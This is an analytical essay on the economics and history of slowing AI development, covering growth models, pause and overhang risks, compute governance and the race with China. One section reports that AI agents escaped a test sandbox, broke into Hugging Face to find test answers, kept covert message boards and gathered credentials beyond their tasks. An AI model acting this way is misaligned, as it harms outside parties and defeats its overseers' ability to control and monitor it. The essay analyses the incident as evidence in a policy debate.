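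Jones built a second model, in which the danger comes all at once when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

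For the higher values of γ, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, but halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, changes it enormously. Longer lives and extinction both affect how long people live, so the falling value of extra income does not shrink the benefit of longer lives. In this model, the best case for hurrying AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

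Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the risk worth accepting. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

Jones says he made up his yearly risks for illustration. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree.

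Jones's models compare using AI with not using it. They leave out the option of waiting until it is safer, which Jones himself mentions and which is their most important omission for the debate about slowing AI. The formulas of his second model give a rough estimate of when waiting is worthwhile. If γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and adopting it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, then waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk to about 9.5%. The models are therefore weak evidence against a short delay that makes AI even slightly safer. They are much stronger evidence against a long one, because the losses from waiting keep adding up after safety research has stopped making much difference.

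### Is AI inevitable?

Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Bhaskar argue in *The Coming Wave* that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it spreads everywhere. They think moratoria on AI are unlikely because neither states nor companies will voluntarily give up such valuable powers. They add that societies whose technology stagnates tend to become unstable and collapse.

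Suleyman's examples of failed containment include attempts to hold back the printing press and the crossbow, and Japan's resistance to foreign technology from the seventeenth century onward. None worked in the long run, according to P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*. But Japan kept out most foreign trade and technology for about two centuries, which would be a success for someone who wants ten more years of safety research. In a passage reprinted in Rowe's *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman also cites the ozone hole as a harm that refrigerator makers never intended. The CFCs that caused it spread around the world, but governments later phased out nearly all of them.

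Suleyman himself does not conclude that governments should give up. His first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible", but a later one is called "Containment Must Be Possible", and the book ends with ten steps towards containment. According to Issues in Science and Technology, three-quarters of the book supports the pessimistic view. His history supports the claim that restraint is hard more than the claim that nobody should try it.

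The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, go further. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They give two kinds of evidence:

- Inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.
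- Societies with no contact develop similar things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, a bureaucracy and cities laid out in grids.

Barnett and colleagues argue that past restraints succeeded when people had to give up little. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so several governments built them despite international opposition. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is an exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They expect AI that does every job to bring advantages quickly, so they think attempts to prevent it will fail.

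Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this as a doctrine of predestination that lets people avoid responsibility for what they build. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. His better example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported before it could compete. He also objects that the Mechanize argument cannot be tested, because its supporters can always say that a technology people gave up was not important enough to count. He asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if automation is inevitable. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded a company that builds AI to help workers compete with automation.

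Societies have gone without useful technologies such as wheels and concrete for centuries, but these cases do not show that rival powers in close contact would do the same when each can see what the others gain. Governments can change the order in which technologies arrive, as they did with solar power, though it took decades.

The coincidences in the history of invention are not enough to support the conclusion Mechanize's founders draw from them. If Bell had given up, Gray would have supplied the telephone, so no single inventor could have stopped it. But both men worked where telephones were legal and profitable. Their example gives one AI company good reason to doubt that stopping alone would achieve much, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the main governments agreed on a limit. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful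 technology, and most proposals for slowing AI ask for delay.

### Pauses that become permanent

Barnett has also worried that a pause could last too long. In 2023, he saw a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through rules with no fixed end date. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he describes three ways this could happen. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, extend a temporary one as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium, or add requirements until nobody can afford to comply.

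He has two reasons to expect that a temporary pause on AI would be extended. First, many researchers fear that an AI system could hide its intentions, and if so, no company could prove that a system is safe. He doubts that anyone could do so within decades. Second, chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could train far stronger models as soon as it ended. Governments would foresee this jump and hesitate to allow it.

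He thinks a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. He estimates that training an AI with human-level abilities could eventually take as little as 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. If a ban made chips eleven times more expensive, three or four halvings would cancel the increase in about a decade. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, and a government would have to police ordinary scientific discussion to stop them. Countries have not managed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does.

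Readers objected that most governments would end a pause rather than build a police state to maintain it, so a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny. They also argued that a pause could allow particular systems as experts found them safe, which would give it a natural way to end. Barnett was sympathetic to other kinds of regulation, such as licences for powerful systems and compulsory insurance for AI companies, but he thought the evidence for catastrophe was too abstract to justify a long halt, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. The evidence has since become more concrete; for example, OpenAI agents escaped from a test in 2026.

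Another reply to the argument is that long halts have happened under ordinary institutions. The American halt in reactor building needed no police state or world government, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Research did not simply move abroad either, because a centre of innovation needs skilled people, investors and customers, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so regulators would have an obvious place to start. A long halt would also slow the search for cheaper training methods, as investors and talented researchers left the field.

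This reply works well for a pause of a few decades, but much less well for one of several centuries, for which there is hardly any evidence. Nuclear power also had substitutes, while a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals. The reactor example also supports one of Barnett's fears, since nobody in 1978 planned a halt of 45 years, and it had real drawbacks.

The fear that a pause would become a permanent ban also conflicts with the claim that AI is inevitable. If someone will build advanced AI whatever governments decide, a pause cannot take its benefits away for good. Opponents can still argue that a pause would do harm either way, but they cannot treat a permanent ban and the arrival of AI despite a ban as both likely.

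### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restriction without relying on explosive growth. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They consider it important, but think people should treat it as a tool rather than as a separate species or a potential superintelligence.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, which Narayanan illustrates with language models in a talk on the paper. Invention produces the models, innovation turns them into products such as code editors, and diffusion is the slow process of people adopting the products and changing how they work. A model can pass a law exam long before law firms know what to trust it with. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because places such as hospitals and power grids have safety rules and good reasons for caution.

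American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. Aalborg University, which teaches their essay, explains that if AI is a normal technology, the government of a country like Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules, and if it is not, the country may need entirely new institutions.

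Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to absorb harms and recover from them. That means better cyber defences, accident reporting and support for the people and institutions that have to adapt. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies, partly because a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

Societies made cars safer in much the same way, and the approach suits harms that people notice quickly and can correct. It offers less protection against dangers that arise before a product is released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test, so the caution of hospitals and law firms made no difference. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that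 the essay is wrong.

A better test is how fast AI spreads through the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly. This test also distinguishes their view from Barnett's. If growth became ten times faster, AI would have to spread through the economy far more quickly than electricity did, and people would have little time to adapt. If AI spreads slowly, resilience looks more sensible, but a pause would also do less harm than Barnett fears.

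## The argument from history for slowing AI

People who want to slow AI also argue from history, mostly from cases in which governments acted too late. Their argument runs like this:

1. Societies usually restrained harmful technologies late, and the delay raised the cost.
2. Dependence on the technology and the influence of its makers caused the delay, and both are now growing around AI.
3. AI's worst harms may be irreversible, so waiting for proof could be fatal.
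4. A slowdown is feasible.
5. So governments should begin one early.

Asbestos, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide are good evidence that societies act late. People warned about all three decades before governments did much, and the delay harmed more people or made the eventual cuts harder. But a list of harmful technologies leaves out the cases in which caution caused the harm. Grace (2022), who thinks a slowdown deserves serious consideration, mentions one such case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

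Where governments acted late on past technologies, they mostly ignored evidence they already had. Nobody can yet measure the harm that superintelligence would do, so the argument for acting before such evidence exists depends on whether the harm would be irreversible.

### Dependence and influence in 2026

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres for AI, which is roughly two-thirds of what the world invested in fossil-fuel supply in 2025. Anthropic has been preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company puts the revenue it could in theory compete for at $30 trillion. Today's products earn a tiny fraction of that, so investors who believe the figure are counting on much stronger systems. If pension funds and small savers buy the shares,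 they too will lose money from a slowdown. Some of the lock-in around AI is forming before those stronger systems exist, whereas lock-in around coal grew after people had built the plants.

The industry is also spending on both sides of the political debate over AI rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours safeguards.

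One reply is that the leaders of AI companies have called for a slower pace, which asbestos companies never did. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September essay. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

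DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 helped the negotiators, although the company opposed a full phase-out until 1988. A company's statement can therefore make a restraint easier to agree on, but it is weak evidence of what the company will do alone. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially since Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

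In autumn 2026 the main resistance to slowing AI came from governments. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. With fossil fuels, companies denied the danger while governments hesitated. The argument from history is right that dependence on AI and the industry's influence are growing, but competition, which worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), may delay action more.

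### How fast to adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In the model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

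A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In the simplest version, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > p × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, which improve at rates G and g respectively. Delta (δ) is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. The discount rate, rho (ρ), is 4%. Dividing a yearly amount by ρ minus its growth rate gives today's value of that amount if it grows forever. The bracket is therefore today's value of everything a trapped sector would lose.

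The remaining term, p, is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman initially assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and half the sectors that use the new technology would be unable to switch back. So p begins at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so p falls while the gain from the better technology grows.

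With damages between one and five times output, and an old technology that improves by 2% a year, their formula gives these shares of the economy that should have switched:

| Years after the start | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

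Adoption should start very slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. After the first couple of decades, a more promising technology should spread more slowly than a less promising one. Its harms grow along with its abilities, so a disaster would do more damage, and a short wait matters less when the long-run benefits are so large. This holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

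Private companies would move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use or creating a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and keeps it out of the riskiest ones until it has a safer record.

The model supports slowing AI less than it first appears to. It assumes that the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so the result favours slow deployment and doesn't address a pause in development. OpenAI's agents did their damage before release, when slow adoption would not have helped. The mathematics also requires growth below the discount rate, which excludes the explosive growth that Barnett expects. The disasters in the model are expensive, but people survive them.

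### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Joshua Gans changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, harm shows up only when people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show up.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if it proves harmful, damage of 4, and that next year counts 90% as much as this year. Without any learning, using AI pays only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. But if people can stop as soon as they see the harm, full use this year reveals the truth. When the chance of harm is m, the expected value of two years is

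1 − 4m + 0.9 × (1 − m)

This is positive when m is below 39%, so it makes sense to adopt a technology that looks like a bad bet, to find out whether it is one. If people cannot stop using it, then with the same numbers full use is best only when m is below about 15%, and nobody should use it when m is above about 28%.

Leaded petrol and asbestos harmed people slowly, so using more of them in the first year would not have revealed the harm. Engineers did learn about car crashes from people driving. AI seems to have dangers of both kinds, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines that case. The paper assumes that a company cannot scale a technology back down, and that it may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Under these assumptions, the best worst-case result comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each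 period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one a regulator would still want to enforce later, so companies have reason to expect it to be enforced.

The Montreal Protocol, with its regular scientific reviews, worked somewhat like this. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result is about the form of the rule, so a regulator who thought AI fairly safe could still set the limit very high.

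Amodei's reason for slowing down now is close to learning by waiting. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But a slowdown can add risk. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using the current one, which builds up month by month. Spreading the same progress over more months leaves the first danger unchanged and increases the second, unless people use the time to make AI safer.

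### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test in which they were supposed to have no internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI called this a "warning shot".

Earlier shocks that led governments to act, such as the London smog, were mostly deadlier than the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the AI agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers. The incident was closer to a near miss, but it changed opinion quickly, and Amodei and the press cite it as a reason for the new interest in slowing AI.

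OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the security team opened an incident, closed one route and then rebuilt the affected server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The people in charge did not know what the board meant, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. This is a small example of a common pattern in which the people who see a warning are not the ones who can act on it.

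How much the incident supports slowing AI depends on its cause. Better containment would fix ordinary negligence, while a tendency that gets worse as models improve is a much better reason to slow down. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether such hacks come from negligence or uncontrollable AI, but the two call for different remedies.

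OpenAI's findings are mixed evidence on whether the agents were trying to seize power. The models were running with reduced safeguards. Of the test tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Many already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had got it. That looks more like obsessive cheating than a plan to seize power. But cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training, and some agents had begun collecting passwords and access for the whole group, beyond what their own tasks needed.

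After the incident, OpenAI delayed some training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring. Early harms like this can prompt action, and people could learn from this one because it was small. The incident slightly weakens the claim that waiting for evidence would be fatal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group of agents with the same faults could take over large parts of the internet, which would be much harder to undo.

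### Few producers and specialised chips

Few restraints in history have had a point of control as obvious as AI's supply chain. A small number of companies make the leading AI models, as was the case with CFCs, and the supply chain depends on even fewer. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

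Chips are harder to regulate than CFCs, however. The Montreal Protocol's members did not need to know who used the gas or for what, but a chip can switch from serving customers to training a stronger model within hours. Chips also keep working for years, so a cap on new ones would leave companies with those they already own.

Slowing down together might suit the leading companies, just as a ban on every producer could suit DuPont. Critics find this suspicious. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. If he was right, a slowdown is more likely but may also be badly designed, for example in a way that protects today's leaders from new competitors.

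### The race with China

CFCs had little military value, and no country feared that a rival could dominate it by using more of them. American officials do fear this about AI. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September 2026. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the democracies' lead over China as large as possible, and he thinks an agreement on a worldwide pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

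In Gan's model, the time available for safety research depends on the size of the leading country's lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that this lead is four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Developing the strongest models would take 18 months at full speed, so a leader willing to take a year longer has 30 months. To keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month, safety research would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. If each halving of the danger takes just under three months of the company's entire computing power, the safety research needs about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months, but the plan cannot work if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

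The New Indian Express describes another model, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends if the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its chips are cut off. The newspaper's columnist points out that Amodei's essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Chip controls still give the leader time, since Gan's 30 months shrink if the lead does, but evidence like the Hugging Face report may do more to make China want an agreement.

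Some writers reject the need to race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a country's authoritarian rule is an internal feature and does not make it a threat to others. Even if that is right about China, each government must still guess what the other would do with a lead in AI, and rivals in the Cold War sometimes guessed badly.

The Cold War also shows that rivals can agree on limits they can verify. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Gan is more hopeful and cites work suggesting that regulators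 can monitor computing power and tell training apart from everyday use. They would probably need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centres, which neither government has accepted. A slowdown among American companies therefore looks feasible for some months. A longer one needs an agreement, for which nuclear arms control is a better precedent than the ozone treaty.

### Rapid catch-up after a pause

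A pause could also make AI more dangerous later. Chips would keep improving during the pause, as Barnett points out, so when it ended AI might jump to where it would have been anyway, with much less time to test each step. Researchers call this stored-up progress an "overhang".

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then returned rapidly to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and in the meantime engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. Fibre-optic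 cables also stalled and then caught up, but they stalled because the next design needed three changes at once, rather than because of an outside event.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The gene-splicing rules that followed Asilomar were stricter than those before the moratorium.
- Investors and talented people leave a field that governments have banned.
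- The input may stop improving too, if the paused technology was one of its main customers.

Most proposed AI slowdowns probably would not slow chip development. A ban on all AI probably would, because AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, whereas builders of record-breaking cars bought hardly any jet engines. But a pause on training alone would let AI companies keep serving customers, and they would keep buying chips.

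In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that waits a year can follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it uses half anyway, it has four times as much for research at every stage as it would have had without the wait, and it advances about twice as fast. Because of this overhang, a pause that ends abruptly risks the rush that people fear, and a speed limit after the pause would prevent it.

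The historical search is mildly reassuring because catch-up is uncommon. But few technologies in the sample went through a full ban and then a full repeal, so there was little chance of finding catch-up. Supporters of a pause also cannot rely too heavily on AI Impacts' first reason for the rarity of overhang, which is that temporary bans tend to stay in place. If that is the reason, Barnett is right to worry that a pause on AI would never end.

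### Does AI have a substitute?

Unlike CFCs, advanced AI has no obvious replacement that would provide the benefits people expect from it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would prevent even a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would mean around 6 million more deaths.

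The narrower tools that the Future of Life Institute proposes as a substitute could provide some of these benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the companies with the most general systems are getting the most striking results. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, which Alberto cites as the best sign of how far ahead Anthropic and OpenAI are. Narrow tools also take experts in each field a long time to build. A general system that could do those experts' work would have no close substitute.

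Narrow AI systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company changed a program that designed medicines so that it searched for poisons instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. A ban on superintelligence that relied on narrow systems as substitutes would still need safeguards for tools like this one.

The lack of a substitute matters less for a slowdown than for a ban, because a slowdown only delays stronger models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a theoretical model of how firms adopt AI, suggests that rapid progress can lead them to delay full deployment, because the systems they install may soon be out of date. If so, slower progress would encourage some firms to make fuller use of the systems they already have.

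A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up whatever only superintelligence can provide, and nobody knows how much that is. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) studies a choice between two competing lines of research and finds that the best way to regulate them depends critically on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. People disagree widely about both for superintelligence. The more likely someone thinks extinction is, the poorer the substitute for superintelligence they can accept.
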